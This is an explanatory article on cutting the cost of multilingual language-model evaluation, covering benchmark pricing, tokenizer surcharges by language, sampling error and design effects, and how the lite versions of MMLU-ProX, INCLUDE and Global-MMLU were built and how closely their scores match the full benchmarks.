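# Evaluating multilingual language models cheaply: lite benchmarks, item selection and dynamic evaluation

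## What it costs to test a model in many languages

A benchmark tests language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a fixed set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to see whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, and others use them to choose between models. A multilingual benchmark asks its questions in many languages, because a model that passes a law exam in English may fail the same exam in Yoruba. Each added language brings hundreds or thousands more questions, and every new model has to answer all of them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get nearly the same result from fewer questions. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on the subject in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and found that most of the growth in this research came after 2024.

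An evaluation script sends the model one question at a time, often preceded by a few solved examples, then extracts the answer from the reply and checks it against the key. An *item* is one question in one language, together with its scoring rule, and *accuracy* is the share of items the model gets right. *Parallel items* are the same question in several languages. If a model scores 75% in French and 50% in Zulu on parallel items, the gap cannot be due to harder questions, though poor translation may still contribute to it.

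The results of many runs form a *response matrix*, with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of a row is that model's accuracy, and the average of a column is the share of models that got that item right. Many of the cheaper methods start from such a matrix, which requires first running every model in it on every item.

### The large benchmarks

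*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) translates MMLU, an English multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, into 41 other languages. Including English, the benchmark has about 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages, or 589,764 in total. The quality of the translations varies. Professional translators worked on 14 of the languages and volunteers on 11, while the other 16 were translated only by machine. In the volunteers' languages, people corrected only 362 questions per language on average, and the rest are Google Translate's output.

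Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *MMLU-ProX* from a harder English test with up to ten answer options instead of four. The benchmark has 11,829 parallel questions in each of 29 languages. Seventy of these serve as solved examples in the prompts, which leaves 11,759 scored questions per language. That is 341,011 scored items across all languages, so a response matrix for the 36 models they tested has more than 12 million cells. They also released a lite version for quick testing, with a fixed set of 588 scored questions per language.

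*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 untranslated questions in 44 languages from 1,926 exams, including school tests, medical and legal licensing papers and driving tests. A Greek question comes from a Greek exam and has no Persian counterpart. This keeps local knowledge in the test, but a gap between a model's scores in two languages may come from differences between the questions.

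MGSM is much smaller, with 250 grade-school arithmetic problems per language. By contrast, two regional collections each have more than 100,000 instances, according to *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026). *AfroBench* (2023) covers African languages with tasks ranging from translation to arithmetic, and *FilBench* (2025) covers Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano with 12 subtasks.

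### What goes into the bill

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to a model charge per million tokens. Output usually costs several times as much as input. Leaving input aside for a moment, the bill for running a test is a plain product:

*items per language × languages × tokens per answer × price per token × repeated runs × models*

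Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the total cost. The number of repeats is easy to overlook. Xuan and colleagues ran MMLU-ProX with five solved examples in the prompt and again with none, and *AfroBench* used several prompts for each task so that the score would not depend on one lucky wording.

MMLU-ProX has 11,759 questions in each of 29 languages, and its lite version has 588 per language. If a model writes 1,000 tokens per answer, the full set takes about 341 million output tokens and the lite set about 17 million. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol at $10.

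| One run of one model | Output tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 1,000 tokens per answer | 341 million | $13,640 | $3,410 |
| Lite, 1,000 tokens per answer | 17 million | $682 | $171 |
| Full, 10,000 tokens per answer | 3.41 billion | $136,404 | $34,101 |
| Lite, 10,000 tokens per answer | 171 million | $6,821 | $1,705 |

Input adds less to the cost. At Astra's rate of $8 per million tokens, each 1,000 tokens of prompt adds $2,728 over the full benchmark, and solved examples repeated across prompts can qualify for a cached rate one-twentieth as high. OpenAI also takes 40% off eligible background requests if the customer can wait up to eight hours, which would reduce the $13,640 to about $8,200. Neither discount cuts the total cost by close to the factor of twenty between the full and the lite test.

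Building a benchmark is a separate expense. For MMLU-ProX, Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated each question, criticised its own translation and revised it. A second model then checked for serious errors, and professional translators rated samples in 15 languages. The expert work took over 400 hours. Xuan and colleagues put the total cost at close to $80,000, which includes testing as well as translation. The translation does not have to be paid for again when a new model is tested.

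The cost also depends on how the answers are marked. Checking a multiple-choice answer against the key costs practically nothing, but a human reader or a second model has to judge each free-form answer, which adds a charge per answer.

Cheaper evaluation methods reduce different parts of this cost. Testing on a subset of the questions lowers the cost of running the model and marking its answers, but it doesn't lower the cost of translation unless the benchmark's makers choose the subset first and translate only that. Predicting a model's score in a language without testing it could save the translation cost too. Some methods need fewer human reviews but still have the model answer every question. A claim of "90% cheaper" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which unit it saves, as Ling and colleagues ask papers to do.

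### The same text costs more in some languages

The worked example used 1,000 tokens per answer in every language, but a token covers less text in some languages than in others. A tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, typically builds its vocabulary by merging character sequences that are common in a sample of text. English dominates those samples, so common English words become single tokens, while words in rarely seen scripts are split into smaller pieces, sometimes single characters or bytes.

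In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens for 2,009 sentences that exist in English and in 25 combinations of Indian language and script. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, which later OpenAI models also used, the Hindi sentences took 1.57 times as many tokens as the English ones, the Odia sentences 5.01 times as many, and the Santali sentences, in the Ol Chiki script, 13.7 times as many. The ratio for Hindi was down from 4.78 with the older GPT-4 tokenizer, but the ratio for Santali was slightly up.

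The extra cost of testing in a language other than English depends on the model as much as on the language. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared the tokenizers of widely used 2026 models on translations of the same news stories. On the six tokenizers that Serval could run over all 124 translations, the median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English. The ratio for Hindi ranged from 1.34 on Google's Gemma 3 to 4.56 on Alibaba's Qwen3, and for Khmer from 2.43 to 14.32. A tester therefore can't use a single cost estimate per language for every model.

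Serval also trained small tokenizers on mixtures of French and English to see how much the training text matters. With no French in the mixture, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With a quarter French, the ratio fell to 1.17, and adding more French lowered it only slightly. This is good evidence for the usual explanation, at least for two languages that share an alphabet. An unfamiliar script raises the token count further, but a language can need many extra tokens without one. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that Yoruba, written in Latin letters, needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, while Bengali in its own script needed 1.56 times as many. For African languages, *The African Language Tax* (2026) points to thin training data and word structure as well as script. Many of these languages build long words out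 of many parts, or mark tone.

At a ratio of 1.57, the Hindi portion of the worked example costs $738 on GPT-6.2 Astra, against $470 for English. The real surcharge is probably smaller, because MMLU-ProX left formulas and program code untranslated, and if a model reasons in English regardless of the question's language, the surcharge applies mainly to the prompt.

Uneven tokenisation also affects scores and price comparisons. A limit on answer length is stricter in some languages than in others. Romanou and colleagues capped step-by-step answers at 1,024 tokens, and under such a cap a model writing Odia with GPT-4o's tokenizer has room for about a fifth of the text it could write in English. An answer that is cut off counts as wrong, so a limit meant to save money can lower the score. Prices per token can also mislead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same rates as OpenAI lists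 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 and $40. But Serval found that the tokenizer of the preceding version, Fable 5.1, split an English text into 84,000 tokens, while most other tokenizers produced 52,000 to 54,000. If Fable 5.2 kept that tokenizer, the same text would cost over 50% more than on a model with the same rates and a typical tokenizer.

### Reasoning models raise the bill

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps count as output. They can affect cost more than all the factors above. When Singh and colleagues tested commercial models on Global-MMLU, they told the models to reply with only the answer option. If each reply is five tokens long, all 589,764 items produce about 3 million output tokens, which cost $118 at Astra's rate. MMLU-ProX has far fewer items but costs over a hundred times as much in the worked example, purely because its answers are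 longer.

Answers can also run longer than 1,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. The model also has a heavier "pro" mode, in which a typical request costs several times more than an ordinary one, according to OpenRouter's *OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra Pro* listing. If we assume 10,000 tokens per answer, even the lite version of MMLU-ProX would cost $6,821 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

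Reducing the amount of reasoning makes testing cheaper, but it also changes the scores, and by different amounts in different languages. Xuan and colleagues, who tested models from 2025, found that thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's score from 17.9% to 35.2% in Zulu but lowered it from 25.7% to 18.8% in Yoruba. Testing a model with reasoning off therefore doesn't measure how it performs when deployed with reasoning on.

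### Who pays

The last factor in the product, the number of models, raises costs for developers because they test checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training, as well as finished models. Testing twenty checkpoints on the full MMLU-ProX would cost about $273,000 at Astra's list price. On the lite version, it would cost about as much as one full run. A developer running its own model needs computing time instead. Xuan and colleagues estimate over 10,000 GPU hours for their 36 models, or around 300 hours on top-end chips for each of the 33 open-weight models they ran themselves.

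Cost becomes a problem sooner for university groups. One run of GPT-4o over all of INCLUDE cost more than $1,000, and Romanou and colleagues called testing at that scale "prohibitively expensive for many researchers".

Miranda and colleagues' survey of 232 papers concerns communities that need a model that both handles their language and runs on cheap hardware. These needs often coincide, since 12 of the 21 countries with more than 100 living languages have low or lower-middle incomes. A group choosing a model needs scores for its own language and task. It also has to test again as new models appear, because published recommendations go out of date. Miranda and colleagues therefore treat evaluation as an essential part of deployment. The ways they list to reduce its cost are lite versions of benchmarks, methods that pick the most informative items, and new tests built from existing datasets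 or documents. They say lite versions are for quick checks during development, not for the scores a developer publishes at release.

A group of this kind tests only one language, so unlike a developer, it can't save money by dropping languages. Testing ten candidates on the full Hindi set would cost roughly $4,700 at Astra's output price, before any token surcharge. The only large saving left is to ask fewer questions in Hindi.

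### The general form of the problem

Ling and colleagues give a definition that covers nearly all of these remedies. Call the units of the full evaluation *U*. These are usually items. Running the model on all of them gives the outcomes *Y_U*, and a rule *G* turns the outcomes into the result, for instance an accuracy or a ranking. The cheaper test collects outcomes for a subset *S* only. A recovery rule *R* then estimates the full result from those outcomes and from any side information *Z*, such as earlier models' answers. The aim is

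`L( R(Y_S, Z), G(Y_U) ) ≤ ε` while `C_comp < C_full`

Here `L` measures how far the estimate is from the full result, `ε` is the largest error the tester will accept, and the two `C`s are the costs of the compressed and full tests. In the simplest case, `S` is a random sample, there is no side information, and `R` returns the accuracy on the sample. If `ε` is two percentage points, the estimate for a model that scores 70% on the full benchmark must be between 68% and 72%.

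The choice of `L` determines what the short test can be used for. `L` can compare scores (*score fidelity*), the order of models (*ranking fidelity*) or one model's pattern of strong and weak areas (*diagnostic fidelity*), and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. The full result also has to stay fixed as the target. Removing faulty questions may well improve a benchmark, but it changes the result that the short test is meant to reproduce. Ling and colleagues call such removal "benchmark repair" and distinguish it from compression.

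The full cost of a method includes building it, refreshing it when models change, and running it on each new model. Building it can be expensive. Suppose a method needs 20 models' answers to all of MMLU-ProX to choose its items, at $13,640 per model, and then needs only as many items as the lite version. It saves $12,958 on each later test, so it breaks even at the 22nd new model. If the 20 sets of answers are already public, it saves money from the first new model. A random sample has no such upfront cost, so it is the natural baseline for a more sophisticated method.

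With many languages, evaluators must also decide whether *G* returns a single average over 29 languages or 29 separate accuracies. An estimate that is five points too high in half the languages and five too low in the rest can meet a strict error bound on the average but would still mislead a group choosing a model for Yoruba.

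## How far a small sample of questions can be trusted

A model that answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly will score a little above or below 80% on a random sample of them, depending on which questions are in the sample. A tester can work out the typical size of this error before paying for a run, using the same short calculation that gives the margin of error in an opinion poll.

### The error of a single score

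Let *p* be the model's accuracy. A randomly drawn item scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1−*p*. Its squared distance from *p* is (1−*p*)² in the first case and *p*² in the second, so the average squared distance, or *variance*, is

`p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)`

Averaging over *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the *standard error*:

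`SE = √( p(1−p) / n )`

About 95% of random samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. At 80% accuracy, that margin is 3.9 percentage points for 400 items, 3.2 for the 588 items in MMLU-ProX's lite version and 0.7 for the 11,759 items in its full version. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample of all the questions its makers could have written, so even a full run measures the underlying skill with some margin of error. A tester who only wants to estimate the full-benchmark score can multiply the sample's margin by √(1 − *n*/*N*), where *n* is the number of items sampled and *N* is the number in the full benchmark. For 588 items out of 11,759, this reduces the margin only slightly, from 3.23 to 3.15 points.

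The 1.96 rule is unreliable for very small samples. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulated tests with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. It recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

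Some of the error arises because the model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Averaging several answers per question reduces that part. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, getting a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third. Spending the same money on twice as many different questions would halve it, so repeats make most sense when the tester has no more questions to ask.

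### Comparing two models

The difference between two scores has a larger error than either score alone. If each model answers its own random sample, the variances add up:

`SE(A−B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )`

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77%, each on a separate sample of 588 items. The standard errors are 1.65 and 1.74 points, so the difference has a standard error of 2.39 points and a 95% margin of error of 4.7 points. A's 3-point lead is smaller than that margin and could easily be due to chance.

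Giving both models the same items, known as *pairing*, shrinks the error. A sample with many easy questions raises both scores, and the subtraction removes the luck they share. Only the items on which the models disagree affect the difference. Say both models are right on 70% of the items, only A on 10%, only B on 7% and neither on 13%. If *b* and *c* are the shares that only A and only B got right, then

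`SE(A−B) = √( (b + c − (b−c)²) / n )`

With 588 items this gives 1.70 points and a margin of 3.3 instead of 4.7. Without pairing, the same precision would take twice as many items per model. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar saving on real leaderboards, where pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models. Pairing requires no extra testing, but the tester has to keep the answers to individual items, not just the totals.

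Even with pairing, 588 items don't settle a 3-point lead. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap δ with 80% probability while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For one right-or-wrong answer per item it becomes

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − δ²) / δ²`

If the models disagree on 17% of the items, as above, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 525 items, a 3-point gap about 1,475 and a 1-point gap about 13,300, which is more than MMLU-ProX has in any language. Kotawala applied the same standard to MMLU-Pro, the English test that MMLU-ProX was built from, and found that its 12,032 questions were too few to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten. When a short test reverses such a pair, little is lost, because the full benchmark hadn't reliably established the order either.

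Comparing many models also makes it more likely that one will look better than another by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations, rather than the intended 5%. With six real models and 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly, but only 3 still did after a correction for the number of tests. Comparing every pair of ten models in each of 29 languages takes 1,305 tests, and about 65 of them would look significant at the 5% level even if all ten models were equally good.

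All these calculations assume that the tester fixes the number of items in advance. Stopping as soon as the gap looks large enough requires stricter rules.

### Translated questions are not new questions

If a test asks the same 400 questions in 15 languages, a model gives 6,000 answers. With *n* = 6,000, the formula gives a margin of 1.0 point at 80% accuracy, which is far too small. A model that doesn't know the boiling point of ethanol in German probably doesn't know it in Italian either, so the Italian answer adds less information than the answer to a new question would.

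Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their remedy, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish, is the *design effect*. If each question exists in *m* languages and the scores on any two versions have correlation *r*, the variance of the overall average is larger than for independent items by a factor of

`1 + (m−1)r`

With 15 languages and an assumed *r* of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8. The 6,000 answers then carry as much information as 750 independent ones, and the margin grows by a factor of √8, from 1.0 to 2.9 points. If *r* were 0, all 6,000 answers would count as independent, and if it were 1, they would carry only as much information as 400 independent answers, one per question. At 0.5, the effective number would stay below 800 even with a hundred languages.

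The true value of *r* depends on the model and the test. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM's 250 questions in ten languages. The naive formula gave 0.86 points, and a version that accounts for the languages sharing the same questions gave 1.62. This implies an *r* of about 0.28, so the 2,500 answers were as informative as about 700 independent ones. With the same *r*, the 6,000 answers in the example would be as informative as about 1,200.

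Other evidence points to substantial overlap, though it is harder to convert into a value of *r*. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found a correlation of about 0.5 between the difficulties of the same questions in different languages, but that describes a population of models, not one model's answers. In *BenchMAX* (2025), two strong models were mostly right in both English and another language, or wrong in both, on more than 75% of items. Much of this agreement could arise by chance. At 80% accuracy in each language, unrelated answers would match on 68% of items, and a match of 75% corresponds to an *r* of only 0.22.

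A tester can get the margin right without knowing *r*. If every question exists in every language, the tester can average each question's scores over the languages and treat the 400 averages as the sample. This gives practically the same result as Miller's formula for *clustered standard errors*, and it also works for the difference between two models. Alternatively, the margin can be found by resampling. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), which uses conversations in ten languages, redraws the source conversations thousands of times, always keeping all ten versions of a conversation together. Scores must be grouped by question, not by language. Fifteen languages would also be too few groups, since clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50, a threshold that *GYROval* (2026) takes from the statistical literature.

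Someone planning a test can estimate *r* from earlier models' results. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on arithmetic problems built from templates, where problems from the same template differ only in details such as names and numbers. A score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and by 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates. Using *r* from a separate set of questions, Qiu predicted that the error would grow by a factor of 3.49, and measured 3.52. The simple design effect fell 13–21% short because it ignores the limited supply of templates. Qiu didn't study translations, but the calculation would be the same for them.

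The design effect matters for an average over languages, including a comparison of two models' averages, but not for the score in a single language. A Hindi score is based on 400 different questions, so its margin is 3.9 points however many other languages the test covers. But the errors in different languages are related. If model A beats model B in 12 of 15 languages, the 12 wins aren't independent evidence, because one set of questions can favour A by chance in all 12.

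The designer of a small multilingual test must therefore choose between asking different questions in each language and repeating the same ones. Using different questions gives the most precise average score, because 6,000 answers then cover 6,000 questions. Repeating them is better for measuring the gap between a model's French and Zulu scores, because pairing works between languages just as it does between models.

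### Score fidelity and ranking fidelity

To judge a short test, researchers run it on models whose full-benchmark results they already know. They usually measure the *mean absolute error*, which is the average difference between a model's short-test score and its full score, ignoring the sign. For models at 80% accuracy, random samples of 588 items from the full MMLU-ProX would have a mean absolute error of about 1.3 points. A better selection method should have a smaller error with the same number of items.

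Ranking fidelity has two common measures. For *M* models without ties, Spearman's correlation uses *d*, the difference between a model's rank on the short test and its rank on the full benchmark. Kendall's uses *D*, the number of pairs of models that the two tests put in opposite order:

`Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / ( M(M²−1) )`

`Kendall = 1 − 2D / ( M(M−1)/2 )`

Both are 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Neither depends on the scores being right. A short test that rates every model 5 points too high has a mean absolute error of 5 and a perfect rank correlation. (Diagnostic fidelity needs measures of its own.)

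A high rank correlation can hide the one mistake that matters, as in this made-up example:

| Model | Full benchmark | Short test | Full rank | Short rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 79 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 81 | 83 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 68 | 70 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 55 | 52 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 41 | 43 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 30 | 28 | 6 | 6 |

The short test puts 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the right order, so Spearman's correlation is 0.94 and Kendall's is 0.87. The pair it gets wrong, A and B, is the hard one to order, while C and F are easy to tell apart even without a careful test. Adding 14 weaker models in the correct order would raise Spearman's correlation above 0.99 without making the test any better at ordering A and B.

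### What very small subsets can resolve

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, therefore grouped pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark. For each gap size, they counted how often a short test ranked the better model higher. The smallest gap at which it did so at least 80% of the time is the test's *minimum detectable ability difference* (MDAD).

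Yauney and colleagues compared four selection methods with random sampling, either from the whole pool or in equal numbers from each subject. They used the published answers of several hundred models to four English benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. In most experiments, each of 50 trials used the answers of 300 randomly chosen *source models* to guide the choice of items, then ranked 50 other models. The subsets had between 10 and 1,000 items, all from a random half of the benchmark, and their results were compared with the full results for that half.

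With 10 items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. On MMLU, random sampling could reliably order only models at least 20 points apart, and tinyBenchmarks, a selection method based on item response theory, only those at least 12.5 points apart. The best method at this size was Anchor Points, which groups items that models tend to answer alike and keeps one from each group. Its Kendall correlation was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, although the smallest gap it could reliably detect was nearly the same on both, at 6 to 6.5 points. The correlation was lower on GPQA because the models' scores ranged only from 21 to 45, compared with 25 to 75 on BIG-Bench Hard, so far more pairs of models were too close to order reliably.

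The advantage of selection shrinks as the subset grows. On MMLU-Pro, random sampling had an MDAD of 6.6 points with 50 items and 4.4 with 100, compared with 4.1 and 3.7 for Anchor Points. From about 250 items, random sampling was competitive on the three larger benchmarks, and every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less. On GPQA this happened at 200 items, but half of GPQA is only 224 items, so the methods could leave out very few. At 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its groups had become too uneven, with nearly half containing a single item and a few large groups each represented by just one.

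The MDAD can be as low as 2 points with 250 items because it sets a weaker standard than the sample-size formula, which gives about 3,300 items for detecting a 2-point gap if the models disagree on 17% of them. The formula requires a gap that clearly exceeds its margin of error, whereas the MDAD only requires the two models to be ranked correctly four times out of five. That can be good enough for choosing a model, since the wrong choice would score only 2 points lower, but it is too weak for a published claim that one model is better.

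Adding more source models did little to improve the selection methods, and adding even a few more items usually helped more. This favours random sampling for a new multilingual benchmark, which few models have answered. However, these results come from English tests and apply to one language at a time. An average over parallel items would also need the correction for shared questions.

Small subsets do worst when the candidate models are similar, as they usually are when a group's hardware limits it to models of a certain size. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter models, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the model pairs differed by 5 points or less. With 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, which still left 21% of the pairs too close to order reliably.

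## Lite versions of multilingual benchmarks

A *lite benchmark* is a small, fixed version of a benchmark that its makers release for quick testing. Everyone tests on the same questions, so different groups can compare their results. Nobody has to run earlier models to decide which items to keep.

Some lite benchmarks are random samples of the full benchmark, while others follow a plan, such as equal numbers of items from each subject. A random sample has an expected score equal to the full-benchmark score, and the error formulas give the likely distance from it. With a planned selection, the expected score is that of a test with the plan's proportions. Even when a lite version started as a random sample, everyone reuses that same sample. If its questions happen to be easy, most models will score too high on it, and testing more models won't average the error away.

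Shrinking a benchmark and repairing it are separate tasks, but some lite versions do a little of both. Global-MMLU Lite leaves out every language without a full human translation or human post-editing, so it is cleaner than Global-MMLU as well as smaller.

### How the makers chose the questions

The three largest examples, as first released, differ in how much they keep and in how they choose it:

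| Lite version | Languages | Scored items per language | Share of full benchmark | Choice of items | 95% margin in one language, at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 29 | 588 | 5% | Random | 3.2 points |
| INCLUDE-Lite | 44 | up to 250 | 5.5% | Random, within regional subjects | 5.0 points |
| Global-MMLU Lite | 15 | 400 | 1% | Balanced by cultural label and subject | 3.9 points |

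Xuan and colleagues chose the items in MMLU-ProX-Lite at random, but the sample they describe is smaller than the actual benchmark. They report drawing 20 items from each of 14 disciplines, which makes 280. The lite version has 658 items per language, of which 588 count towards the score and 70 serve as solved examples. They also report 20 items per discipline for the sample that translators checked, so they may have mixed up the two descriptions.

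Equal shares would mean 42 scored items per discipline, but there is a hint against that too. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, used only the STEM-related categories of the lite version and had 257 questions per language, which isn't a multiple of 42. A plain 5% sample seems more likely, since 5% of 11,759 rounds to 588. Large disciplines would then have more items than small ones, and the lite average would directly estimate the full average. Anyone who wants a separate score for law or physics would need to count the items in the released files first.

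Romanou and colleagues reduced INCLUDE in two steps. INCLUDE-Base has 22,635 questions, with at most 500 per language from subjects that involve regional knowledge and 50 from STEM. INCLUDE-Lite is a random sample of 10,770 questions from Base, all from region-specific subjects. In the full collection, 34.4% of the questions need no regional knowledge, such as those in mathematics and physics, so a model that is strong in algebra but weak in Greek history loses an advantage on the lite version. Romanou and colleagues also dropped questions with fewer than four answer options and cut longer lists to four, which raises the chance of guessing a five-option question correctly from 20% to 25%.

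Global-MMLU Lite differs most from its full version, because Singh and colleagues wanted to separate questions that depend on cultural knowledge from those that don't. They took 50 English questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three people reviewed each question and marked whether answering it requires knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. If half or more of the reviewers chose the same tag, the question counts as *culturally sensitive*, and otherwise as *culturally agnostic*. This made 792 questions (28%) sensitive and 2,058 agnostic. Each translated question has the same label as its English original.

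The lite version has 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions in each of 15 languages, including English. To fill both halves from the same subjects, Singh and colleagues excluded 14 subjects whose labelled questions were all sensitive or all agnostic. World Religions and Moral Scenarios had only sensitive questions, while 12 others, such as econometrics and computer security, had only agnostic ones. They took five questions of each kind from most of the remaining subjects. Anatomy and high-school mathematics had only one sensitive question each, so each contributes one question of each kind. Some business and medical subjects contribute extra questions, and the two general-knowledge subjects contribute 60 between them.

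A question can be labelled "culturally sensitive" without concerning the culture of the people who speak the test language. Among the labelled questions with a single culture tag, 86.5% involve Western culture. Among those with a single region tag, 64.5% involve North America and 20.4% Europe. The sensitive half of the Yoruba test therefore consists largely of questions about the United States and Europe, asked in Yoruba, so it measures little of what a model knows about Nigeria.

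Ojo and colleagues made AfroBench-Lite for African languages, and Micallef and Borg made a lite version of MELABench, which tests Maltese. Developers can shrink a benchmark with many tasks by dropping whole tasks as well as individual questions. Dropping tasks saves money quickly, but each dropped task changes what the average score means. A single-language benchmark such as MELABench can save money only by dropping tasks or questions.

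### How closely lite scores match full ones

Xuan and colleagues tested models on the full and lite versions of MMLU-ProX and found that scores differed by an average of 1.14 percentage points. The gap was 0.4 points for DeepSeek-V3, 1.1 for GPT-4.1, 1.3 for o4-mini and 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1. For Wolof, one of the hardest languages in the benchmark, they report differences below 1 point.

That is about what chance alone would produce. For a model at 70% accuracy, the score on a random sample of 588 questions differs from the full-benchmark score in one language by 1.5 points on average. Averaging over 29 languages reduces this error less than it would if each language had different questions, because the questions are translations of one another. If the correlation between a model's results on two language versions of a question is between 0.28 and 0.5, the expected error of the overall average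 is between 0.8 and 1.1 points. The comparison gives no sign that the lite version is biased or that it is more accurate than a random sample of the same size.

Xuan and colleagues also found that the lite version ranks the models in almost exactly the same order as the full benchmark. But these models were easy to rank because their scores were far apart. On the full benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 75.5%, GPT-4.1 72.7%, DeepSeek-V3 70.5% and Phi4-14B, the weakest in the comparison, 49.9%.

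The results for INCLUDE look even better. Romanou and colleagues report that no model's scores on Lite and Base differ by more than 1 point. GPT-4o, given five solved examples and instructions in the question's language, scored 77.1% on Lite and 77.3% on Base. Across all 17 combinations of model and prompting method they tested with instructions in the question's language, the average difference is 0.36 points.

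But this check was almost certain to succeed, because Lite contains nearly half of the questions in Base and the two scores are largely averages of the same answers. For a model at 55% accuracy, the score on a random sample of that size would fall within 0.7 points of the Base score 95% of the time. The comparison also doesn't cover the larger reduction, from the full 197,243 questions to Base, in which the share of questions without regional content fell sharply. It supports using Lite in place of Base, but it can't show that either reproduces the score on the full collection.

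Models with similar scores can swap ranks even with this much overlap. With English instructions, Gemma-7B was 0.1 points ahead of Qwen2.5-7B on Lite and 0.3 points behind it on Base. Neither gap is large enough to matter, but a ranking by Lite score would still put Gemma-7B above Qwen2.5-7B.

None of these averages show the error in individual languages, either. With 250 questions, a score of 55% in one language has a margin of error of about 6 points.

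### A balanced test measures a different mixture

Global-MMLU Lite should not be judged by how closely its score matches the full benchmark's, because Singh and colleagues say they aimed for a balanced dataset, and balancing changes the score. Culturally sensitive questions make up 28% of the labelled sample but half of the lite version. In the full study, the larger open-weight models averaged 66.8% on sensitive questions and 61.6% on agnostic ones. Weighting these averages by their shares in the labelled sample gives 63.0%, while weighting them equally gives 64.2%. The change in weights alone would therefore move the score by more than a point, however many questions the lite version had.

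Besides these weights, the lite version changes which type of question is easier. Models scored higher on sensitive questions than on agnostic ones on the full set, but on the lite version they scored higher on the agnostic half.

The mix of subjects explains this. STEM accounts for 45% of the agnostic questions in the labelled sample but only 3% of the sensitive ones, while humanities and social sciences account for 82% of the sensitive questions. The models Singh and colleagues tested generally did better in those subjects than in STEM. Such a difference in subjects can reverse a comparison. Suppose a model scores 84% on agnostic history questions and 80% on sensitive ones, and 54% on agnostic mathematics questions and 50% on sensitive ones. Its score is 4 points lower on sensitive questions in both subjects. But if 90% of the sensitive questions are history and 70% of the agnostic ones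 are mathematics, the model scores 77% on the sensitive questions and 63% on the agnostic ones. If each set had equal numbers of history and mathematics questions, it would score 65% on the sensitive questions and 69% on the agnostic ones, the same 4-point difference as within each subject.

Matching the subjects therefore makes Global-MMLU Lite better for testing whether cultural content makes a question harder, but it also makes the lite score a poor estimate of the full score. Reweighting the answers can't fully correct this, because the lite version has no questions from the 14 excluded subjects and only about ten from most of the others.

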